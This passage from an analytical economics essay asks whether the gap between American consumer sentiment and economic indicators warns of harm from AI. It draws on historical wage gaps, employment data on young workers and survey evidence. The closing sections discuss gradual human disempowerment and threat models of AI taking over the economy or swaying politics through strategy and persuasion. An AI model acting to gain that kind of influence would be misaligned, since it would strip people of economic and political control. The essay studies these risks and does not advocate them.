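Kelsey O'Connor and Graham therefore turned to a much older survey in *Longer, More Optimistic, Lives* (2019). A long-running study of American families had asked people between 1968 and 1975 how confident they were that their lives would work out as they wanted. The more optimistic people lived longer on average, and here at least optimism was measured before the deaths. O'Connor and Graham then estimated how optimism had changed up to 1995. It fell most among people who had not finished high school, the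 group in which deaths of despair later rose most.

This looks like a warning that came twenty years early, but nobody saw it at the time. The survey stopped asking the question in 1975, so the later decline is a prediction from people's education, income and other characteristics, not a record of what they said. The early figures also show black Americans as less optimistic than white Americans, yet it was white Americans whose midlife death rates rose after 1999. A low level of hope therefore did not predict which group's death rates would rise, though a fall in hope may have.

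Economists also dispute how much despair contributed to the rise in drug deaths. Christopher Ruhm estimated in 2018 that worsening local economic conditions explained less than a tenth of it, and put more weight on the supply of dangerous drugs, first prescription opioids and then heroin and fentanyl. Despair and supply can work together, since hopeless people may be more likely to take drugs that are easy to get. But if supply was the main cause, even a perfect measure of hope would have given only a weak warning of when deaths would rise.

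### Wages and heights in early industrialisation

Britain's industrial revolution is the closest precedent for the worry that growth can bypass workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. The name comes from Friedrich Engels, who described the pattern in his 1845 book on the English working class. American productivity has outgrown real hourly wages in a similar proportion since the end of 2019, though over less than seven years instead of sixty.

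| Period | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

In Allen's explanation, new machinery made capital more valuable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the middle of the 19th. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% to about half. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits, so capital per worker slowly grew. Once investment had caught up with what the new technology required, wages began to rise with productivity, and by 1900 labour's share was back where it had started.

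The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes these figures. He thinks wages grew faster and GDP more slowly than in the series Allen uses, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing. Others blame the pause on bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker, but argues that labour's share changed little. On that reading, employers paid workers roughly in line with the value of what they produced, and purchasing power lagged because food prices and rents rose faster than the prices of manufactured goods.

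Contemporaries could see the distress without statistics. Millions of people signed the Chartists' petitions for the vote between 1839 and 1848. But nobody calculated national income regularly until the 20th century, so contemporaries had no regular measure of it to compare with the distress. Modern historians constructed the wage and output series that Allen compares.

Even a correct reading of the gap would have been a poor guide to the future. Engels published at about the time the pause was ending. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay flat under capitalism, but they rose 123% between 1840 and 1900. The gap reflected unequal gains, but not a permanent loss. It closed because factories still needed workers, so the recovery offers little comfort to anyone who expects AI to replace people instead of employing them.

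In the United States, the evidence of hardship comes from adult height, which depends partly on food and illness in childhood. Using army records, economic historians such as Richard Steckel and John Komlos found that American-born white men born around 1860 were 2 to 3 centimetres shorter than those born around 1830, although income per head rose by roughly half over the same period. They suggest that food became more expensive for people who moved off farms, and that crowded towns and better transport spread disease.

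Army records cover only men who enlisted, so Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz objected in 2017 that the decline in height might not be real. In a growing economy, tall and healthy men can find better work than soldiering, so the army gets shorter recruits even if the population's average height hasn't fallen. Ariell Zimran (2019) estimated who chose to enlist, corrected for it, and still found a decline, though a smaller one than in the raw records.

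Nobody could have used this evidence as a warning, because adult height shows harm only years after it happens. A child who was badly fed in 1845 reached full height in the 1860s, and historians assembled the averages more than a century later.

### Sentiment at elections

Elections offer a larger sample than revolutions, and they test whether voters act on how they feel or on how the economy is doing. Ward (2019), in *Happiness and Voting Behavior*, matched about 140 general elections in 15 European Union countries since 1973 to surveys of life satisfaction taken shortly before each vote. Life satisfaction explained about 9% of the variation in the governing parties' vote share within countries, and economic growth about 6.5%. When one model included both measures and the other main indicators, a one-standard-deviation rise in life satisfaction went with a gain of about 6 points for the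 governing parties, compared with 3 for a one-standard-deviation rise in growth. Ward's later article, *Happiness and voting* (2020), reached the same conclusion.

Life satisfaction predicts elections somewhat better than GDP, but neither predicts them well, since each leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained. People are also happier when their own party is in power, which could produce the same correlation even if happiness didn't affect votes.

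Federica Liberini and colleagues avoided this problem by following 4,882 people in Britain from 1996 to 2008. When a person became satisfied with life, they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to support the party in government, and 1.6 points more likely after allowing for their finances. People who had lost a husband or wife became less happy and less likely to support the government, although the government had nothing to do with the death. This is good evidence that governments lose votes when people are unhappy. But voters seem to blame governments for misfortunes of every kind, so votes may be an unreliable guide to what people think of the economy. Ward mentions research in which American incumbents gained votes after the local college football team won.

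People who are less satisfied with their lives are less likely to vote. In a survey of about 1,300 Americans in 2000, people who were very satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than those who were not very satisfied, after allowing for education, age and political views. Many people in a country could therefore be discontented without it showing much in election results.

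Ward's evidence concerns satisfaction with life as a whole, while the Michigan index is based on questions about the economy. Recent American elections are mixed evidence on whether that index predicts how the president's party will do. In 2024 the economy was growing well, sentiment was low, and the president's party lost the White House. In November 2022 sentiment was even lower, at about 57, yet the president's party lost only nine seats in the House of Representatives, far fewer than usual in a midterm, and gained one in the Senate.

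### The arithmetic of a weak alarm

How far a gap should change anyone's mind depends on two rates: how often a gap appears when the danger is real, and how often it appears when it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the economy is starting to leave most people behind. Suppose also that a gap appears in 80% of such cases and in 40% of ordinary times. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 are dangerous, and 40 of those show a gap. The other 950 are ordinary, and 380 of those show one too. So a gap appears 420 times, and it is a true alarm in 40 of them:

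probability of danger, given a gap = 40 ÷ (40 + 380) ≈ 9.5%

The gap nearly doubles the probability of danger, but it is still unlikely. The figures are invented for illustration, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

| Probability before (%) | Gap appears in true cases (%) | Gap appears in ordinary times (%) | Probability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 11.6 |
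| 5 | 80 | 10 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 80 | 2 | 67.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 33.3 |

An alarm that caught every true case would be hardly more informative than one that missed a fifth of them, while cutting false alarms would help far more. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out danger. In the first row, a period without a gap still has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, and some kinds of danger may not produce a gap.

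Case studies provide little evidence about the rate of false alarms. Researchers can look for signs of unhappiness before revolutions and epidemics to estimate how often a gap came before trouble. To estimate how often no trouble followed a gap, they would also have to study quiet countries, which few books cover. The existing evidence suggests that false alarms are common. Arampatzi and colleagues cite several cross-country studies, including one by Graham and Eduardo Lora, which found that people in fast-growing economies are on average less happy than people in slow-growing ones at the same level of income. In China, life satisfaction fell in the 1990s as the economy boomed, according to research they also cite, but the government is still in power.

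Looking back also lets researchers choose the measure. The cases here rest on ladder ratings, optimism, wages and the heights of soldiers. Suppose a historian checks ten unrelated indicators, each with a one-in-five chance of having worsened in the years before any given date. There is an 89% chance that at least one worsened, whether or not anything was about to happen. An indicator named in advance is therefore much stronger evidence than one found later in the archives.

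Repeated low readings don't make the warning more convincing by themselves. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the probability in the example from 9.5% to about 17%, but the Michigan index for November isn't independent of the index for October. If the price shock of 2021 and 2022 is still lowering the index, sixty low readings are closer to one piece of evidence than to sixty.

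A probability of 9.5% can still be worth acting on. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent the harm entirely is worth its cost at 5% if the harm exceeds $20 billion, and at 9.5% if the harm exceeds about $10.5 billion. A weak alarm therefore justifies cheap precautions, such as collecting better data on who gains from growth, well before it justifies expensive ones.

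## How much of the present gap AI can account for

The gap can be a warning sign about AI only if AI helped cause it. Sentiment was already 11 points below the misery line in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so much of the gap clearly came from something else. By March 2024, when many Americans had tried a chatbot, the gap had narrowed to 8 points.

AI could still explain some of the widening since then. The gap was 34 points in November 2026, 26 more than in March 2024. The move to web interviews probably accounts for about 9 of those, which leaves 17. Morris's price model misses 2026 by 12 points, and the Chicago Fed's much larger correction leaves almost nothing to explain. AI could therefore account for between zero and about 17 points, all of which have other possible explanations.

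### What else moved sentiment in 2025 and 2026

Most of the widening came before Americans were paying much attention to AI. In April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Michigan index fell to 52.2. Unemployment was 4.2% and inflation 2.3%, so the misery line predicts about 91. The gap was therefore 39 points, slightly larger than at the record low of May 2026. The University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy*, a July 2026 interview with Joanne Hsu, starts from the premise that most consumers were not thinking about AI a year earlier.

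In 2026 the conflict with Iran gave people a new reason to be pessimistic. *Anxiety grows about jobs and economic prospects* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the index fell about 11% in April, to a preliminary 47.6. It fell in every age group, income group and party. AI should worry office workers more than roofers, so a fall this even looks more like the effect of a price that everybody pays. Austan Goolsbee made a similar point to Scanlon about gasoline. People who drive past a sign for $6 diesel will say the economy is bad.

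The recovery fits the same explanation. In February, before the conflict, consumers expected prices to rise 3.4% over the next year. By October they expected 4.7%, according to the University of Michigan, and by early December 3.5%, according to KSEV Radio. By then sentiment had risen 11 points from its May low and was higher than a year earlier. There is no obvious reason why worry about AI would have eased in those months.

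Between October 2025 and the preliminary reading for October 2026, Michigan's measure of current conditions, which includes whether it is a good time to buy big household items, fell 23.7%, while its measure of expectations fell only 6.0%. Hsu attributed a plunge in buying conditions in October 2026 to high prices and borrowing costs. Fear of AI is mostly fear about the future, so it should have lowered expectations more than current conditions. The larger fall in current conditions is therefore good evidence that such fear did not cause the decline over that year. This evidence doesn't cover 2024, and AI might still have raised some of the prices people complained about.

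### Polls on AI, jobs and personal finances

The timing of Americans' general worry about AI also doesn't match the gap. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, when sentiment about the economy was recovering. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, while the gap has widened.

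A poll by Bentley University and Gallup also fits poorly with the idea that AI explains the gap. Gallup reported that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before 2026, the years when the gap widened most. Semafor reported that the share who thought AI did more harm than good then rose from 31% to nearly 40%, and reached nearly half among adults under 30.

Expectations about jobs are a more plausible explanation for the gap, because they at least worsened while it was widening. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), the share who expect AI to mean fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs.

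People are much gloomier about what AI will do to the country than about what it is doing to them. In a Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI mostly hurt American job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). On the national economy the split was 42% to 27%, and on people's daily lives the negative side led by only 5 points. In a February Economist/YouGov poll, 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 17% a positive one (Draeger 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The Philadelphia Fed (2026) found in April that workers mostly denied that AI was affecting their own jobs or career opportunities but agreed that it was affecting the job market as a whole. Such worry would lower answers to the two Michigan questions about business conditions in the country but have little effect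 on answers to the ones about people's own finances.

Americans also expected a worse job market in general. A New York Fed survey from December 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *Americans Say Job Prospects Are Worst in 12 Years*, found hopes of finding a new job at a 12-year low. On average, people put the chance that unemployment would be higher in a year at 41.8%. The Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox argued in January 2026 that worry about the near-term job market was a neglected part of the gap. He may be right, but AI need not be the reason for the worry. Employers were hiring few people and laying off few, which makes it harder to change jobs whatever the cause.

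The most direct link between AI and household finances comes from questions the Boston Fed added to the New York Fed's survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI rose sharply between the two surveys and affected how much people expected to save in the coming year. More workers expected to save less, and the researchers suspect that the cost of living made the worry worse. Economists would usually expect people who fear for their jobs to save more, so some of these workers may have had less money to put aside. In that case, AI anxiety and tight budgets would appear in the same households without one causing the other.

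### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Whether AI has already damaged anyone's job prospects is a separate question from whether people fear it. The best-known evidence that it has comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a revision of an August 2025 study. The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by how far language models could speed up their tasks.

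Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their headline figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise. The losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while young workers' employment held steady or grew in those where people mostly work alongside it.

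Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have shown that AI caused this, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the decline in the most exposed group from 18% to 9%. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge taught in universities, though, that adjustment may remove part of its real effect. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and 13 points of their later 30-point relative decline only reversed that boom. The Census Bureau's national survey shows a difference of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agree closely for finance, information and professional services.

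Interest rates may also explain the fall in entry-level hiring, because they began to rise in March 2022. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, questioned whether AI was removing entry-level jobs and prompted a test of interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Their August revision supports this, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate and the decline continued long after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that with the fullest set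 of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

A harder objection is that young office workers also fared badly in earlier downturns, long before language models. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data to compare young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. By the end of 2025, the relative employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 0.18 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 16%. The same classification of industries gives falls of 0.17 and 0.19 for the recessions of 2001 and 2008 and their aftermaths. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too in those episodes, which apparently has not happened this time, so the recent pattern is somewhat unusual.

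Other researchers find little change in unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June, July and August 2026, because unemployment among new graduates peaks in summer. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, a weakness that EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* also points out. Fairlie and Wu therefore calculated a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. It was nearly 2 percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment and jobs that people can do from home, so remote work may be a factor. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a literature review, notes that adjusting for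 remote work weakens the apparent effect of AI in some settings.

Swedish evidence is closer to the Stanford result. ProMarket describes a study by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues that found little effect of AI on the total number of jobs but slower hiring of the youngest workers. Graduates have less doubt than economists about AI's effect on hiring. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without receiving an offer. But a graduate can't tell from a rejection whether the employer gave the work to AI, cut its budget or preferred somebody else.

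AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations since about 2024. Total employment in the payroll sample still grew 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, so the losses are too narrow to have changed most households' circumstances.

### How the AI build-out could raise household costs

AI can also lower sentiment by raising household electricity bills, even among people who never think about AI. Data centres use a lot of electricity. If demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price rises for everybody, and utilities that build power lines for data centres may spread part of the cost across all their customers. Electricity makes up roughly 2.5% of the CPI, so a 10% rise in household electricity prices would raise the index by about 0.25%.

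That would make people unhappier without necessarily widening the gap, because higher inflation also lowers the sentiment that the misery line predicts. The gap would grow only if people minded electricity bills more than the bills' weight in the inflation basket implies. They may well, since bills arrive every month and households can't easily avoid them, but this is a guess.

AI may also be raising interest rates, which the CPI leaves out. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with home buyers for the same savings. If the construction boom also pushes up prices, the Federal Reserve may keep its own rate higher for longer. If these two effects together raised mortgage rates from 6% to 6.5%, the monthly payment on a new 30-year loan of $320,000 would rise from $1,919 to $2,023. Nobody knows how much of today's borrowing costs is due to AI, and the conflict with Iran, inflation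 and government borrowing are also raising them.

AI can also widen the gap by raising the sentiment that economists predict, even if actual sentiment doesn't change. The Brookings model includes the stock market and total consumption, and enthusiasm for AI has raised both. Both increases lead the model to predict higher sentiment, although most households own few shares. The misery line doesn't have this problem, and it still shows a large gap.

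### Adding up the effects

The Michigan index's formula gives a rough idea of how large these effects might be. The index falls by about 0.3 points when 1% of respondents change one answer from favourable to unfavourable.

Young workers in exposed jobs made up about 4% of employment in the payroll data in 2022. Relative to 2022, their employment is 21 points below that of their peers in other jobs, so the missing jobs are about 0.9% of the total. The table assumes that 0.9% of respondents switch their answers from good to bad on all five questions. To estimate the effect of fear, it assumes that the extra 7% of adults who expect AI to reduce jobs switch from good to bad on both questions about national business conditions. For the effect of mortgages, it uses a quarter of the effect on shelter costs that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated for a two-point rise in rates.

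| Effect of AI | Fall in the index (points) | Increase in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| More people expecting job losses | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mortgage rates half a point higher | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Electricity 10% dearer | 1.2 | 0 |

The gap widens by about 6.5 points, or a little over a third of the 17 points that AI could explain and a fifth of the whole gap in November 2026. Some of the assumptions are generous. Many of the people who newly expect AI to destroy jobs were probably already pessimistic about the economy, and neither rise in costs comes from an estimate of what AI has done. One assumption could be too cautious, because the effect would be larger if enough of the 64% who in 2024 already expected fewer jobs have since come to take the threat more seriously and changed their answers.

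### Americans and other rich countries

If the gap were only an American problem, it would have fewer possible causes. Graham, Klein and Parikh (2025) found in a Brookings paper, *What the Numbers Don't Tell*, that Americans were more dissatisfied with their economy than people in comparable countries, although the United States had recovered best from the pandemic. The growth rates they list imply that American GDP was about 9% higher in 2023 than in 2019, compared with about 2% in Britain and France and 1% in Germany. Consumer confidence in the European Union reached its low in October 2022 and then rose steadily. Early in 2024, 65% of Europeans described their economic situation as good.

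AI is an unlikely explanation for this contrast, since Europeans could use the same chatbots and most of the data come from before 2025. The United States also differed from Europe in many other ways, and several of them could explain the contrast. Graham and colleagues point to housing. The average American home gained nearly $100,000 in value between 2020 and 2022, about four times what the earlier trend implied, while European house prices returned to their trend. They also point to politics. The share of Republicans who called the economy good or excellent rose from 18% at the end of 2016 to 81% just before the pandemic, while Democrats' views changed far less. Despair is a third possible explanation. Deaths of despair rose faster in the United States after the pandemic but not in the EU, and young Americans have been getting unhappier since about 2011.

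The comparison covers only a handful of countries that differ in many ways, so it can't separate the causes. The survey questions also differ. The Europeans were describing their own circumstances, while much of the American evidence concerns the national economy, and people often rate their own lives more highly than their country. Britain doesn't fit the contrast either, because its public was nearly as gloomy as the American one despite weak growth. That fits the view that high prices matter more than growth. Bolhuis and colleagues also found large gaps in Germany and Spain, so even the claim that Americans are unusual depends on the measure.

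A comparison that includes 2025 and 2026 would be more informative about AI. AI investment has been heavier in the United States than in Europe, so its effects on share prices and borrowing should be larger there, while fear of job losses could spread anywhere. The tariffs and the conflict with Iran would still complicate the comparison.

### A better test

Researchers could learn more by comparing people within one country who differ in how much AI threatens their work. Both groups see the same gasoline prices, the same news and the same president. The test would go like this:

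1. Ask respondents to a monthly sentiment survey for their occupation, or for their last one if they aren't working.
2. Give each occupation a fixed exposure score, so that people who leave exposed jobs because of AI still count as exposed.
3. Track sentiment in the exposed and less exposed groups from well before ChatGPT's release, to check that they used to move together.
4. Compare how much each group's sentiment changed afterwards.

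The estimate is the difference between two changes:

AI effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose sentiment fell from 80 to 58 among exposed workers and from 74 to 57 among less exposed workers. Exposed workers' sentiment fell 22 points and the other group's fell 17, so the estimated effect of AI on exposed workers is a fall of 5 points. If they make up a third of respondents, AI has lowered the overall index by about 1.7 points. The other 17 points of the fall came from something that affected both groups.

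The surveys needed for this nearly exist. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* uses questions that researchers have asked twice, a year apart. The Michigan survey interviews many people more than once, but its sample is small for this purpose. If the exposed and less exposed groups each make up a third of the sample, the difference between their monthly changes must be about 12 points to be significant, compared with 4.8 for a change in the whole index. Pooling twelve months before and twelve months after lowers the threshold to about 3.4 points, which would be low enough to detect the effect in the example.

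Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, so a sharper test would compare workers' sentiment before and after their employers adopted it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen took a step in this direction with employment, finding that jobs for the most exposed young workers fell about 19% in the states where people use AI most, and fell least where they use it least. But firms don't adopt AI at random. A company in trouble may buy AI and cut jobs at the same time, and its staff would be unhappy even without the AI. Workers may also start to worry years before their employer adopts AI, which would lower their sentiment in the "before" period and hide part of the effect.

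The comparison also misses any worry that both groups share. A nurse whose own job is safe may still fear for the economy or for her children's careers, and the Philadelphia Fed's findings suggest that this kind of worry is common. An experiment could detect it by showing a random half of respondents a short, accurate summary of the evidence on AI and jobs before asking the five Michigan questions. If sentiment were lower in that half, the difference would show the effect of thinking about AI on people's answers about the economy, including those of people who have no reason to fear for their own jobs.

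## Whether people would notice a loss of economic power

An experiment of that kind could detect worry about AI, but people might lose influence over the economy without worrying. Surveys would then show a contented public while the danger grew, and nobody would have much reason to investigate. Past gaps between statistics and sentiment have often been false alarms, but missing a real danger could do more harm.

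### Welfare and power

Welfare is how well people live, including what they can buy, their health and their relationships. Economic power is how much they can change the economy by working, spending, owning and voting. Most people in rich countries have gotten both largely from a job, which pays them a wage and gives them labor they can withhold. This is probably why debates about AI often treat welfare and power as one thing.

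Suppose a warehouse worker earns $50,000 a year. The company replaces its staff with robots, and the government taxes the company to pay each former worker $60,000 a year. The worker is 20% richer and has more free time, but has lost economic power. Previously, the workers could close the warehouse by going on strike, and one who disliked the job could look for another employer. Now they have no work to withhold, and the government is their only source of income. In the Michigan survey, the worker would probably still report being better off than a year ago and say it was a good time to buy major household items.

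| | People keep their power | People lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rises | Ordinary growth | Relative disempowerment |
| Welfare falls | Recession | Absolute disempowerment |

We can use sentiment surveys to distinguish the rows of this table, but not the columns. A loss of power affects survey answers only if it also lowers people's welfare, or if people notice the loss and mind it.

### How influence could fall without complaint

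Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity, and they think government could change in a similar way. AI might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while citizens found it harder to understand or influence what officials did. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence over the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. The comparison is a poor guide to public opinion, though, because Indigenous peoples know what they lost and have protested about it for generations.

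Government payments that replace wages could also keep people content. Someone who receives a payment on time every month may not think about who controls it until the government cuts it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get much of their news and analysis from AI, along with advice, therapy and companionship. AI companionship might make lonely people happier, which would be a real gain in welfare, but it might also weaken the friendships and associations through which people organise. Kulveit and colleagues also think societies take years to learn to recognise the risks of a new technology, as happened with spam and social media.

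AI-written news could have a large effect on sentiment. If cheerful summaries moved 10% of respondents from a bad answer to a good one on both Michigan questions about national business conditions, the index would rise by about 6 points without any change in people's lives. There is no evidence that this is happening, and AI news could just as easily make people gloomier, since alarming stories also hold attention.

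### Getting used to change

Even people who minded losing influence at first might get used to it. The best evidence on this concerns income. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time, yet countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer. O'Connor (2026) stresses in *The Easterlin Paradox* that this applies to trends over ten years or more, because happiness usually falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. Easterlin and O'Connor found no meaningful link between long-run growth and long-run changes in happiness in data covering up to 123 countries. In Nigeria, GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell.

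People may not feel richer as incomes rise because they get used to having more, or because they compare themselves with others whose incomes have also risen. Both tendencies could hide a loss of influence. After ten years on a basic income, people may stop comparing it with working life, and if everyone loses influence together, nobody falls behind their neighbours. But if a few owners kept control, comparison would make the loss easier to notice, because people would see others with the power they had lost. Happiness appears to respond more strongly to economic decline than to growth, but a slow loss is more likely to go unnoticed than a sudden one.

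Other economists dispute the paradox. According to Reason (2020), Daniel Sacks, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2012 that growth raises happiness over time and that the effect doesn't stop at any income level. O'Connor replies that many such critics measure short-run swings instead of long-run trends.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small effect. By the largest estimate that O'Connor cites, a country that grew one percentage point faster every year would need about a century to raise average happiness by one point. By then its income would be about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been, so each doubling of income would bring about 0.7 points. That is larger than the effect across individuals, whose existence hardly anyone disputes. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, estimate that doubling one person's income raises their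 rating by only 0.3 points out of 10. Using Gallup data from over 150 countries, they also find that once they account for social conditions such as health and social support, income has a significant effect of its own in poor countries but not in rich ones.

If Easterlin's critics are right, rising incomes could raise people's ratings enough to mask a loss of influence. If Easterlin was right, extra income would not compensate people for long, but they might also adapt to the loss. So surveys would give a clear warning only if people lost something they don't get used to and money doesn't easily replace.

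### When the scale moves

People can also report the same happiness while their lives get worse, because they may change what they mean by a good life. Suppose someone's life is worth 60 units, and the best life they can imagine is worth 100. Asked to rate their life from 0 to 10, they answer 6. If a war then cuts the value of their life to 42 and the best life they can imagine to 70, they still answer 6.

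Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that something like this happened in Ukraine, where average life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018 despite the Russian invasion. They detect the change in scale by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how they rate the same period later. The person in the example called their old life a 6 at the time but would now rate it at about 8.6, because 60 is 86% of 70. The difference suggests that the scale has shrunk. After correcting for this and for errors of memory, Prati and Senik find that the invasion made Ukrainians considerably less satisfied. Applied to the United States from 1959 to 2008, the method suggests that Americans' well-being rose roughly in line with GDP, though how closely depends on assumptions about how the scale moved.

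Prati and Senik don't claim to have ruled out real adaptation. People may have become harder to satisfy, or they may be more satisfied but rating their lives more strictly. The survey answers would look the same either way. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes a test. If people have grown happier but rate more strictly, their scores should predict big life decisions less well than they used to. Separately, the Ukrainian average leaves out millions of people who had left the country by 2023.

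Average life satisfaction can hold steady through an invasion, whatever the reason, so it may not warn of a loss of economic power. The Michigan index is less prone to this problem because its first question asks people to compare their finances with a year ago rather than place themselves on a scale. But someone who loses a little influence every year may never see a large change from one year to the next.

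### Life in oil states

Oil states are the usual parallel for a country that no longer needs its citizens' work, and some of them already combine comfortable lives with little power for ordinary people. The table shows people's average ratings of their own lives, from the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026 full country rankings our favourite finding* (2026), and each country's type of government, from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

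| Country | Life rating (0–10) | World rank | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.882 | 17 | Democracy |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.821 | 21 | Autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.817 | 22 | Autocracy |
| United States | 6.816 | 23 | Democracy |
| France | 6.586 | 35 | Democracy |
| Kuwait | 6.543 | 40 | Autocracy |

People in Saudi Arabia and the United States rate their lives almost identically, although V-Dem counts the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic countries in the world. The United Arab Emirates ranked fourth of 147 countries for freedom to make life choices, according to Madhyamam's *UAE ranks 21st globally, first in Arab world in 2026 Happiness Report* (2026). That measure is about people's freedom to choose what they do with their own lives, so people can feel free without having any say in who governs them.

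Money probably explains much of this contentment. Gulf News' *Why the UAE is still the happiest country in Arab world* gives the Emirates' GDP per head as $69,564. Bahrain and Oman, which have less oil wealth per person, ranked 55th and 58th for happiness. The comparison supports the idea that income can hide a lack of power, but only while income is high.

The parallel has several limits. Most of these monarchies are older than their oil wealth, so they show how people live without power rather than how people react to losing it. Foreign workers do much of the work, and in the Emirates they and their families are most of the population, so the national average may be a poor measure of how citizens feel. People in an autocracy may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. O'Connor adds that the ladder question behind these rankings may be more sensitive to wealth and power than an ordinary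 question about life satisfaction, which could inflate rich countries' scores.

Gulf rulers still need people to keep them in power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even autocrats need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and must consider the risk of an uprising. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Gulf governments increased public spending. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to spend this way, and its citizens might not stay comfortable for long.

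Kuwait may provide a better test of how people react to losing power. It had an elected parliament with real influence until the emir suspended it in 2024, and Democracy Without Borders lists it among the ten countries that V-Dem newly identified as becoming more autocratic in 2025. If Kuwaitis' ratings of their lives hold steady over the next few years, that would be evidence that people can lose political influence without reporting worse lives. A fall would be harder to interpret, because oil prices or regional conflict could also cause one.

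### Whether GDP would warn in time

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against relying on GDP as a warning that AI is taking over the economy. GDP might seem a better warning than people's moods, because such a takeover should make the economy grow unusually fast. But Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, though possibly through different advances and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to arrive together.

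AI may well influence politics before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up growth, AI has to be cheap enough to replace millions of workers, and firms need time to design products, build factories and overcome regulations. Political influence may require much less. A system that costs $1 million a day would be far too expensive to run a warehouse, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves, or AI persuasion might confuse public debate so badly that people couldn't agree on a response.

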